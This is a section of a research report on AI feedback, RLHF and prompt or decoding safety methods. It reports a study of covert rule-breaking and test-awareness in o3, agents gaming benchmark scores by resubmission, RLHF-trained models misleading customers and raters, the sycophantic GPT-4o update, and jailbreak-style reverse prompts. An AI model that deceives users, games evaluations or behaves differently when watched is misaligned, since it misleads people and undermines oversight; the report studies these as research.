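Written rules can do more than guide a labelling model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tried giving the rules directly to a model that scored each answer during training, with no preference pairs and no separate reward model. The scoring model read an instruction describing a good answer and assigned a probability to every mark from 1 to 10. The reward was the average mark, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

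$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Raters preferred summaries from direct scoring to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version that first trained a reward model on labels from a model of the same size. Direct scoring also avoids outdated labels, but it takes more computing because a language model has to grade every answer throughout the training run.

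Rubric-based rewards divide this single mark into separate criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer recommends urgent care, mentions a dangerous drug interaction and doesn't invent a diagnosis. A grading model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, reported relative gains of up to about 30% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over training with a single overall mark.

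The TikTok study hints at why separate criteria help, although it concerned labels rather than rewards. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question about hostility, it flagged 62% of comments in a group about welfare and economic competition. When they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 34%, almost exactly the human rate. With a single question, the model had apparently treated any angry comment near the topic as hostile.

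Someone still has to write the criteria. The 2026 project on long research reports learned its rubrics from human preferences, so using rubrics did not remove the need for expensive human comparisons.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons through the policy to an answer. A second model that can see the policy grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the grading model supplies the reward. People write the policy, but they don't write the answers or label pairs of answers.

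In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this approach on covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their test scenarios, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after training. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Models behave better when they recognise a test, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

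### Automating the researchers

When labels are cheap, staff are the largest expense in a small training project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of the staff's work. The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Every method trained the model's weights, though only for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so the study is not evidence in favour of training-free methods.

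The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked in parallel on one problem at a time, such as deception, social bias or leaking private information. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it on a small open model and saw the resulting benchmark scores before trying again. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark data. Most methods trained the small model on a selection of its own outputs.

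For all ten problems, the best-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the researchers attempted. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

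Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about \$4 an hour, compared with the \$150 an hour they paid people. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost \$960, excluding GPU time and the other agents that reviewed the literature and checked the code. One person working for eight hours would cost \$1,200. Using agents could save a lot of time on experiments, but people still chose the problems, validated the benchmarks and designed the safeguards against cheating. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

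In another test, on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some supervised training on alignment, and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its best attempt. The 2,400 examples are less than a hundredth of the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3, but this ratio overstates how much less data a general assistant would need, because Tülu 3's training had to cover far more than ten known problems.

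### When the labelling model is wrong

A model trained on AI labels can learn the labelling model's mistakes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives this warning about its own method and adds that reinforcement learning may amplify the bias. It recommends trained human experts for medicine, law and employment.

In the TikTok study, for example, every AI labelling set-up flagged more hostility than people did in comments about border control, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Splitting the question in two didn't help. The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11–30% of errors came with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% with human labels. If a moderation team sent only uncertain cases to a person, nobody would review many of the worst errors.

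Collecting more AI labels doesn't fix this. Majority voting helps only when labellers make different mistakes, but two models from different companies both flagged border control too often. Sampling one model repeatedly can even make the labels worse. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging 16 separate rationales per pair lowered agreement with human labels from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how random the sampling was.

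Defenders of AI feedback can fairly reply that human labels are noisy too. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on an estimated 73–77%. Developers can also measure and reduce known faults in AI labels, such as position bias. The most convincing reply is to reserve human labels for testing. Hakimi and colleagues found the border-control problem because they had 1,200 comments with several human labels each. Their human study of 5,000 comments cost only \$416.

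Human tests work best when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people can't do this for much of alignment research, and that automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided the hardest cases by choosing problems with established benchmarks, and they say their results may not extend beyond such problems. Some of those benchmarks also used a language model as the judge. If the judge misses the same kinds of errors as the model that produced the training data, a high score won't reveal them.

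### Does training still need a lot of human data?

Training no longer needs hundreds of thousands of human labels to correct common, measurable faults. AI labels at \$0.0011 each would reduce the cost of the hypothetical 100,000-pair project to about \$258,000, most of it for staff.

A small dataset can also make human labels affordable. At \$20 each, 2,400 pairs would cost \$48,000, so if that many were enough, a hospital or law firm could pay experts instead of relying on a model's judgement. Whether 2,400 is enough depends on the starting model. The cheapest results above began with models that had already learned to follow instructions or had some alignment training, and that earlier training also cost money.

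It is less certain that staff costs have fallen. The automated researchers made it cheaper to try out methods, but a team still needs people to decide what the model should do and check that it does. A training-free method needs much of the same work, so it saves much less over this leaner kind of training than over classic RLHF. That smaller saving comes mostly from skipping the training runs and the engineering around them.

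## What RLHF does to each trustworthiness property

In the most direct test so far, by Li and colleagues, RLHF improved one of five trustworthiness properties, made three worse and left one about the same. They trained three Pythia base models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights) and the base model Llama-7B on about 100,000 prompts with answer pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. Its labels record which answer people preferred overall, with no separate labels for truth, bias or privacy.

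The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers (SFT), then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before SFT, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO, so the results show at which stage each change happened.

### Five results and the stages behind them

| Property | Average change after RLHF | Stage behind most of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
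| Stereotypical bias | 150% more agreement with stereotypes | SFT |
| Machine ethics | 31% fewer wrong acts missed | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower accuracy | SFT |
| Privacy | 12% more leakage | PPO and DPO |

These percentages are relative to the starting score. For example, a 25% fall in truthfulness would take a model from 40% correct to 30%, rather than 15%. In the ethics test, the share of wrong acts that the models failed to identify fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Those drops of 18.5 and 16.5 percentage points are relative falls of 33% and 29%, which average 31%. In the bias test, agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% to more than 80%.

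SFT caused most of the drop in truthfulness and the rise in bias. A language model wrote the preferred answers used at that stage, so Li and colleagues' models were partly learning to imitate an older chatbot. A team that sees the same problems could replace its SFT examples and keep its preference training.

Toxicity barely changed. Li and colleagues think the two stages worked against each other, because SFT teaches the model to copy the toxic answers among the preferred ones, while PPO and DPO teach it to favour the usually less toxic answer in each pair. About 5.7% of the preferred answers scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Privacy got worse mainly during PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons based on helpfulness make a model more willing to do whatever the user last asked.

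### How much the tests can show

The ethics and bias results may both partly reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". Questions in both tests ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose". Every act in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the correct answer. In the bias test, "yes, I agree" always counted as biased. A model that said "yes" more often in both tests would therefore look more ethical and more biased, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

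This is an inference from the design, and the researchers didn't test it. They attribute the rise in bias to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A uniform shift towards "yes" can't explain all of the results, because agreement with stereotypes rose by more than 40 points while the ethics score improved by less than 20. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test would help show whether the model's moral judgement had improved, because a model that had only learned to say "yes" would call those acts wrong too.

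The truthfulness test has a different weakness, which is that small models often score close to the 20–25% they would get by guessing among its four or five options. If a model started at 32%, a relative fall of 25% would leave it at 24%, roughly chance level. Format also matters, because the model had to repeat the correct option. Before training, the smallest Pythia model failed to repeat any of the options 8.2% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report this rate after training, so formatting errors could account for part of the fall.

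In the privacy test, a model that gives out a protected phone number breaks its instructions, but it reveals the number only to the user who supplied it. The test measures whether a model follows a confidentiality rule when a later request conflicts with it, which is narrower than whether it leaks secrets to strangers.

Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. Their own experiments offer little evidence on size because the initial SFT learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was 50 times smaller for the two largest models than for the smallest. Current assistants are also far larger than the models in the study and go through much more varied training. The study is good evidence that training on generic preference data can make a model less trustworthy,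 but it doesn't show that RLHF necessarily does so.

### Tracing harm to individual training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to identify which training examples caused the changes. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this 100,000 times would be impossibly expensive. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving a training example more weight without retraining:

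$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the model's weights change. A negative score means that giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the loss on $z'$, so the training example supports the behaviour in the test example, while a positive score means that it works against that behaviour.

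For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 7 billion rows and columns. Li and colleagues therefore used DataInf, an approximation that works one layer at a time and is more accurate for models with few trained weights. They had trained all the weights, so they first compressed the changes to each model's weights into the small matrices that LoRA adds.

Each test example paired a model's answer before a training stage with its answer afterwards. The loss was the ordinary SFT loss, the DPO loss or, for PPO, the reward model's loss. The researchers then reversed the scores' signs and scaled them to between −1 and 1. A positive contribution score means a training example pushed the model in the direction it moved. For bias, that usually means the example did harm, while for ethics, where the models improved, it means the example helped.

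In some cases, a few examples had most of the influence. During SFT of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution to the change in truthfulness was only 0.021 because most examples contributed very little. This makes data pruning, or removing harmful examples before training, promising. If most of the harm comes from a small part of the dataset, a team could remove that part and keep nearly all its labels.

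Li and colleagues suggest pruning high-scoring examples but didn't test it. They chose some examples that a person would judge harmful and found that the scores mostly matched that judgment. A better test would remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number at random.

The theory is also weaker than the paper suggests, because it relies on the losses being convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A loss can be convex in a model's output scores, but it isn't convex in a neural network's weights, which are what the formula concerns. For PPO, the method's scores also describe the reward model rather than the language model that users talk to. Until someone does the retraining test, the method's scores are best used to choose which examples a person should review.

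### Why people's preferences can work against truth

Sycophancy is a more general explanation of how preference training can damage truthfulness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the HH dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

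Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also did better, so the labels favored both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. They compared sycophantic answers, which convincingly agreed with the user, with answers that corrected the mistake. The preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the sycophantic answer higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions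 got harder. They had no internet access, so they often had to judge unfamiliar facts by how convincing an answer sounded.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) distinguished appropriate agreement from sycophancy by checking whether the user's claim was valid. In the HH dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 14.5 points when users made valid factual claims, but only 3.4 when they made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Much of the preference for agreement was therefore reasonable.

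The results varied a lot between datasets. For the same invalid moral and personal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries, the preferred answers were slightly less agreeable than the others. A team that collects labels from its own users may therefore get more sycophantic data than one that recruits a varied group of annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the labels, so they can't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce in a model.

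### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the size of the effect for the ideal RLHF solution. Suppose a user states something false and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. With the same symbols as in the RLHF formulas earlier, the change after training is:

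$$P_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

The term $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that agree with the false claim, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that don't. Sycophancy rises when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, which lets training move the model further, it rises to about 65%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same one-point advantage with $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 2.7%. The same reward therefore does much less harm to a model that already resists a false claim than to one that is unsure.

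RLHF can increase sycophancy even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Strong training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can include a few very persuasive wrong ones.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. With best-of-N sampling, generating more answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

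Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it can have this problem too if a team uses the same reward model to choose answers. Changing the reward model's instructions can help. Sharma and colleagues got Claude 2's preference model to make less sycophantic choices by adding a user request for truthfulness to the conversation it was shown.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't test it in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N sampling. Applying the penalty requires recognising both that a claim is false and that an answer agrees with it. The second is especially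 hard when the answer is vague.

Replacing human labels with AI feedback can also encourage a model to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained a small Llama model with two sets of rules for each, one promoting the value and one promoting its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules promoting the values and 36.9% with the rules promoting their opposites. The difference is modest for values chosen to produce an effect, but a team could avoid it by reading its grading rules before training.

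### When users and raters reward the wrong answer

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because of good results in user trials, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* The testers had instructions to focus on tone and style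 and were not explicitly warned about sycophancy.

The case shows a practical weakness of preference data. If a company trains a model to please users and then tests it by asking whether they are pleased, the test can miss the problem. The case isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Raters can also reward an answer because they fail to spot its mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) calls it "U-Sophistry" when ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Its experiments compare people's judgements with known correct answers before and after RLHF, which shows whether approval rose because the answers improved or because people missed more errors.

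In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and found a very large effect. The models acted as assistants in a simulated shop, helping a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it or came with no information about it.

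| What the assistant knew about the product | Claimed it had the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It gave no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. These estimates remained much more accurate than its claims to customers. The model still had information about the truth but had become less likely to report it.

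The ethics test needed examples with different correct answers. If the shop had sold only products with the feature, RLHF would have appeared to raise accuracy from 87.5% to 97.8%. The other two rows show that the model had learned to say "yes" far too often.

The shop is an extreme case, because training rewarded the assistant for pleasing customers before they could discover the truth. RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language by about 8–10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, and by about 4–10% on political questions.

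### Evidence that RLHF can help

Large projects with more targeted data have produced much better results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on two tests of bias.

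*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) also reports large gains for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from about 50% for the pretrained model to 64% for the chat model. Toxic outputs fell from about 25% to nearly zero.

These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' findings, but the projects differed. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed guidance on truth and harm. Meta collected separate preference data for helpfulness and safety. Both companies also trained much larger models and tested them on written answers instead of multiple-choice questions. Their comparisons include the effects of SFT and other safety training, so they don't show how much RLHF alone contributed.

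Separating the labels matters because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks how to make a weapon, a detailed answer may be the most helpful and a refusal the least harmful. With a single preference label, the annotator has to decide which quality matters more, and the label doesn't record the reason for the choice. A reward model trained on these labels may score dangerous answers too highly if enough labels favor detail, or train the language model to refuse harmless questions if enough favor refusals.

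Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learned a reward $r$ for helpfulness, while another learned a cost $c$ for harm. Training then aimed for the highest reward that kept the average cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] \leq d$$

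The algorithm increases the penalty for harm when the average harm score is above the limit and reduces it when the score is below, which gives helpfulness more weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test fell from 53% to 2.5%. Labelling costs more because each pair of answers needs two judgements. A model can also meet a limit on average harm while still giving a few very dangerous answers, if most of its answers are safe.

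The training algorithm also affects safety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) compares PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO by training Llama-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data. KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad, while ORPO combines imitation and preference training without a reference model. PPO and DPO produced the safest models. ORPO produced the least safe model, which did much worse on prompts unlike its training data.

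DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers to unfamiliar prompts, while SFT alone did worst, which suggests that preference training can repair some of the weaknesses left by SFT. But Janiak and colleagues used SFT as their starting point, so their comparison doesn't show whether the final models were more factual than the base model. Their factuality results are also less reliable than their safety results, because people agreed with the automatic judge on only 77.6% of factuality judgements, compared with 98.4% of safety judgements.

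### What targeted data can fix

**Safety** has the best evidence for targeted training. Safe RLHF greatly reduced harmful answers by using separate harmlessness labels, and Janiak and colleagues also found that preference training with safety data helped. Teams should include harmless requests that sound dangerous in the training data, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse too much.

**Toxicity** should be fairly easy to reduce, since an automatic detector can find many of the bad examples. A sensible first experiment for a team using HH would be to remove the 5.7% of preferred answers with high toxicity scores before SFT. This would not remove polite but harmful instructions, which need safety labels.

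**Truthfulness** is harder because the labels are only as accurate as the annotators' knowledge. Annotators need time, sources or expert knowledge. The data should include confident users who are wrong, and it should also include users who are right, because otherwise the model could learn to contradict everyone. For questions with checkable answers, a computer can supply the reward without relying on human approval.

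Evidence on **bias** is weaker. InstructGPT didn't clearly reduce it, although the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced social bias in a small model. SFT caused most of the increase in bias in Li and colleagues' experiment, so examples that reject stereotypes are an obvious addition to the SFT data. The data also needs true statements about social groups, so that the model can't score well by rejecting everything.

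**Privacy** training should include cases like those in Li and colleagues' test, where a user asks for information that an earlier instruction protects. Annotators can label these cases easily if the rule is clear. But even better training can't guarantee secrecy, so if a customer has no right to see a phone number, it is safest to keep it out of the model's input.

**Machine ethics** first needs a better test, with a balanced set of right and wrong acts, to show whether generic preference data improves moral judgement or mostly teaches the model to say "yes". If the data improves judgement, a team may not need special training data for simple cases such as cheating in an exam.

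## Changing the prompt or the decoding

Better training data can fix many of these faults, but only if a team retrains the model. Without retraining, the team can still change the prompt or the way the model selects each token. Prompt methods require little beyond the time to write and test the wording. Decoding methods vary much more in the work and computation they require. Some only subtract one set of token scores from another, while others search through many possible answers using a reward model that somebody had to train on preference pairs.

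### Putting safety instructions in the prompt

The input to a chat model usually starts with a system prompt from the developer, followed by the user's message. A developer can put safety rules in the system prompt, as Meta did in its default prompt for Llama 2.

A self-reminder adds instructions before and after the user's message. The first tells the model to answer responsibly, and the second repeats this just before the model starts writing. The repetition should make it harder for a long or manipulative message to override the instructions. A developer can also put examples in the prompt, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal.

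*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these prompts on two "uncensored" Llama models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions without any safety examples. It measured the share of harmless answers each model gave to 100 requests from each of several collections, including AdvBench and HarmfulQA.

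| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B, HarmfulQA | Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | Llama 3 8B, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety prompt | 52% | 36% | 80% | 57% |
| Self-reminder | 70% | 49% | 91% | 80% |
| Examples of refusals | 90% | 45% | 97% | 69% |

Both additions helped, but the better one depended on the test. Examples of refusals did best on AdvBench, while self-reminders did best on HarmfulQA. The four-point gap for Llama 2 could be chance with only 100 requests, though the same pattern is stronger for Llama 3. A team that tested only on AdvBench would have picked the examples and had less protection against requests like those in HarmfulQA.

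Goal prioritisation uses a prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness and gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful request with a refusal. The prompt also includes an instruction to make a brief safety check before answering. Without the harmless example, the model may start refusing ordinary questions too.

Intention analysis uses two turns. In the first, the model states what the user is really trying to achieve. In the second, it answers with that analysis in view:

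$$z \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{analyse}}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{analyse}}, z)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $x_{\text{analyse}}$ is the instruction to identify the intention, $z$ is the resulting analysis and $y$ is the answer. This should help against jailbreaks that hide a harmful aim behind other text, because the model states the aim plainly before deciding whether to help. But if the model wrongly describes a harmless request as dangerous in its analysis, it is likely to repeat the mistake in the second turn.

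A separate check might work because models sometimes detect that a request is unsafe but answer it anyway. Si and colleagues describe this finding, which comes from the research behind SAGE, another prompt method. SAGE makes the model judge the request before answering, within a single turn. A related method has the model draft an answer, checks whether the draft is harmful and, if so, replaces it with a refusal.

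All these methods work through an ordinary programming interface, even with a closed model. With a retrieval system, a team can also insert different rules for different countries, which would be awkward with training. But Pan and colleagues point out that space is limited. Llama 2 13B can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, so long instructions and examples leave less room for the conversation.

The main weakness of prompting is its sensitivity to wording. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments in which replacing a few words in a system prompt could make a model much less safe. The model has no fixed rule that the developer's text always takes priority. Its behaviour depends on everything in the input, including text from a user trying to get around the instructions. A prompt that works on one model can also fail on the next version, so a team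 has to retest it after every upgrade.

### Comparing two sets of token scores

A model can also pay too little attention to a well-written safety prompt. Contrastive decoding makes the prompt's effect stronger. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Contrastive decoding computes a second set of scores that represents unwanted behaviour and subtracts it:

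$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t - \lambda\, z_t^{\text{unwanted}}$$

The model chooses its next token from the adjusted scores $\tilde{z}_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in where the unwanted scores come from.

ROSE runs the same model with two system prompts and compares the scores each run gives to possible next tokens. One run uses a normal safety prompt, and the other uses a reverse prompt that encourages harmful answers. Users don't see what the reverse-prompt run would have written. ROSE adds each chosen token to both runs, then compares their scores again for the next token.

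Suppose the answer to a harmful request could start with "Sure" or "Sorry". With the safety prompt, their scores are 2.0 and 1.5, so "Sure" has a 62% chance. With the reverse prompt, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. Subtracting half of the reverse-prompt scores from the safety-prompt scores leaves 0.5 for "Sure" and 1.25 for "Sorry", which lowers the chance of "Sure" to 32%.

Zhong and colleagues reported that ROSE improved safety by up to 13.98 percentage points on written answers from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, as judged by ChatGPT. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the average gain was about one point. Qwen-chat 14B, which had been through RLHF, improved by only 0.4 points in both Chinese and English. Zhong and colleagues also ran the harmful requests from XSTest, but Si and colleagues' survey lists no test of over-refusal for ROSE, so part of the gain on harmful requests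 could have come with more refusals of harmless ones.

Subtraction can shrink the gaps between token scores. If both prompts give exactly the same scores and $\lambda$ is 0.5, every gap halves. The top token stays the same, but a system that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will make odd choices more often. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the highest-scoring token. Zhang and colleagues found that safety first rose and then fell as they increased $\lambda$, because too strong a penalty also suppressed good tokens. They recommend setting $\lambda$ to 0.4 or 0.5.

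Their own method, adversarial contrastive decoding, replaces the two written prompts with "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that take the place of words in the model's input and can be adjusted by gradient-based training. They used ChatGPT to write 200 safe and unsafe requests, and an uncensored Llama 2 model to produce 600 pairs of requests and answers. They then tuned one soft prompt to encourage refusals of harmful requests and another to encourage compliance. Tuning took a few minutes of GPU time per model.

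Across seven models and five collections of harmful requests, the average share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4% with contrastive decoding and tuned prompts. Hand-written reverse prompts, as in ROSE, reached 84.4%. Subtracting the scores from a run with no system prompt reached 85.4%, so writing a harmful prompt brought no benefit on average. Most of the improvement came from subtracting a second run's scores, and tuning the prompts added the rest.

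The method computes gradients for the soft prompts, so it isn't strictly training-free, but it needs no human preference pairs. It also helped weakly trained models far more than others. Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, both trained with RLHF, already gave harmless answers to 98–100% of the requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A method can improve little on a preference-trained model when the test is this easy. The requests were direct, so the result doesn't show how the two models would handle jailbreaks.

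### Using a model's earlier layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) applies the same idea to truthfulness without a second prompt. A language model processes its input through a series of layers and normally computes token scores only from the last layer's output. *DoLa* also computes scores from earlier layers' outputs, to see what the model would have written if it had stopped there.

For easy words, such as "was" or "the", the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers. For names and dates, it kept changing until near the end. The researchers took this as a sign that later layers add factual knowledge, so they favour tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one:

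$$\text{score}(v) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_{\text{last}}(v)}{q_{\text{early}}(v)} & \text{if } q_{\text{last}}(v) \geq 0.1 \times \max_w q_{\text{last}}(w) \\[2ex] -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, $q_{\text{last}}(v)$ and $q_{\text{early}}(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ at the last layer and an earlier layer. For each token, DoLa selects the earlier layer in a chosen range whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.

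Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while "Olympia", the right answer, rises from 0.1 at the earlier layer to 0.4 at the later one. Ordinary decoding would pick Seattle. DoLa compares the ratios of later to earlier probability, which are 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, and picks Olympia.

The condition on the right of the formula removes unlikely tokens. Without it, a nonsense word whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and score higher than both cities. The condition also helps the model choose easy words, whose ratios stay close to 1, because it usually leaves few other candidates.

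Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA base models. It raised the share of written TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. TruthfulQA counts declining to answer as truthful but uninformative, so it helps to look at truthfulness and informativeness separately.

| Model | Truthful | Declined to answer | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
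| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

The two smaller models gave more true answers. The 33B model improved mostly because it declined fewer questions, and its share of truthful answers fell. That trade-off may suit a general assistant, but a medical service might prefer the model that declined more often.

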